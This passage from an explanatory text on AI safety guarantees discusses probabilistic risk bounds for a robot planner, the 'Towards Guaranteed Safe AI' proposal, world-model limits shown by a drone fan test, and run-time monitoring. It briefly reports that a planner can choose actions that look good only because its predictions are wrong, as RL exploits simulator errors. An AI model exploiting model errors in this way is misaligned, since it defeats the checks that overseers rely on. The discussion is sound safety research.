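A 5% risk over 50 steps allows a risk of only 0.1% per step. The team would need at least 999 recorded steps, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list and the bound is infinite.

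This claim is stronger than the quadrotor's 95% at each state because the probability applies to the whole planned run. But it assumes that errors during use come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The planner can break this assumption by choosing actions that look good because the prediction is wrong, just as RL exploits errors in a simulator. Nath and colleagues reduce this danger by recording varied runs and keeping the planner near situations in the data, but they can't prove that the assumption holds when the lighting changes or an unfamiliar object appears.

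The team tested the approach in simulation and on hardware, on tasks including navigation, picking up objects and handling a rope. They report that it was safer than earlier planners.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

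The quadrotor had a small-scale world model (two equations with a bound on the disturbance), specification (stay between floor and ceiling) and verifier (the reachability calculation). As with run-time assurance, nobody has to prove anything about the learning program itself.

The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for an open environment. Fisac and colleagues describe "the contingency of all guarantees upon the validity of the model" as a fundamental limitation. Their model failed when someone switched on a fan in a laboratory, and a street contains far more that a model could leave out. Safety is also harder to specify in an open environment, because no formula defines harm to people the way a single inequality defines keeping a drone off the floor.

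One reply is that a world model can be crude as long as it is cautious. The bound of ±2 metres per second squared did not model the physics of airflow, but it was adequate until the fan started. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want world models to represent uncertainty. But a bound wide enough for every possible event would often leave no safe action, as in the example where a strong enough disturbance empties the safe set.

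Engineers can also restrict where the machine operates, as the Air Force does with the X-62A. This makes an adequate model much more plausible, but it excludes the open environment that the objection is about.

Monitoring is a more promising answer, and the fan test directly supports it, because the drone stayed off the ground after its model had become wrong. Monitoring requires a warning while the danger is still avoidable and a safe state to retreat to. A drone can often climb and hover, and a robot arm can usually stop. A car on a freeway can't always stop safely in its lane, and an AI system may have no safe state to retreat to once people have acted on its advice.

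Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help build the world models and find the proofs, which could remove much of the labour. A computer can check a finished proof no matter who wrote it, but someone still has to compare the model with the real world to find out whether it leaves out something like the fan.
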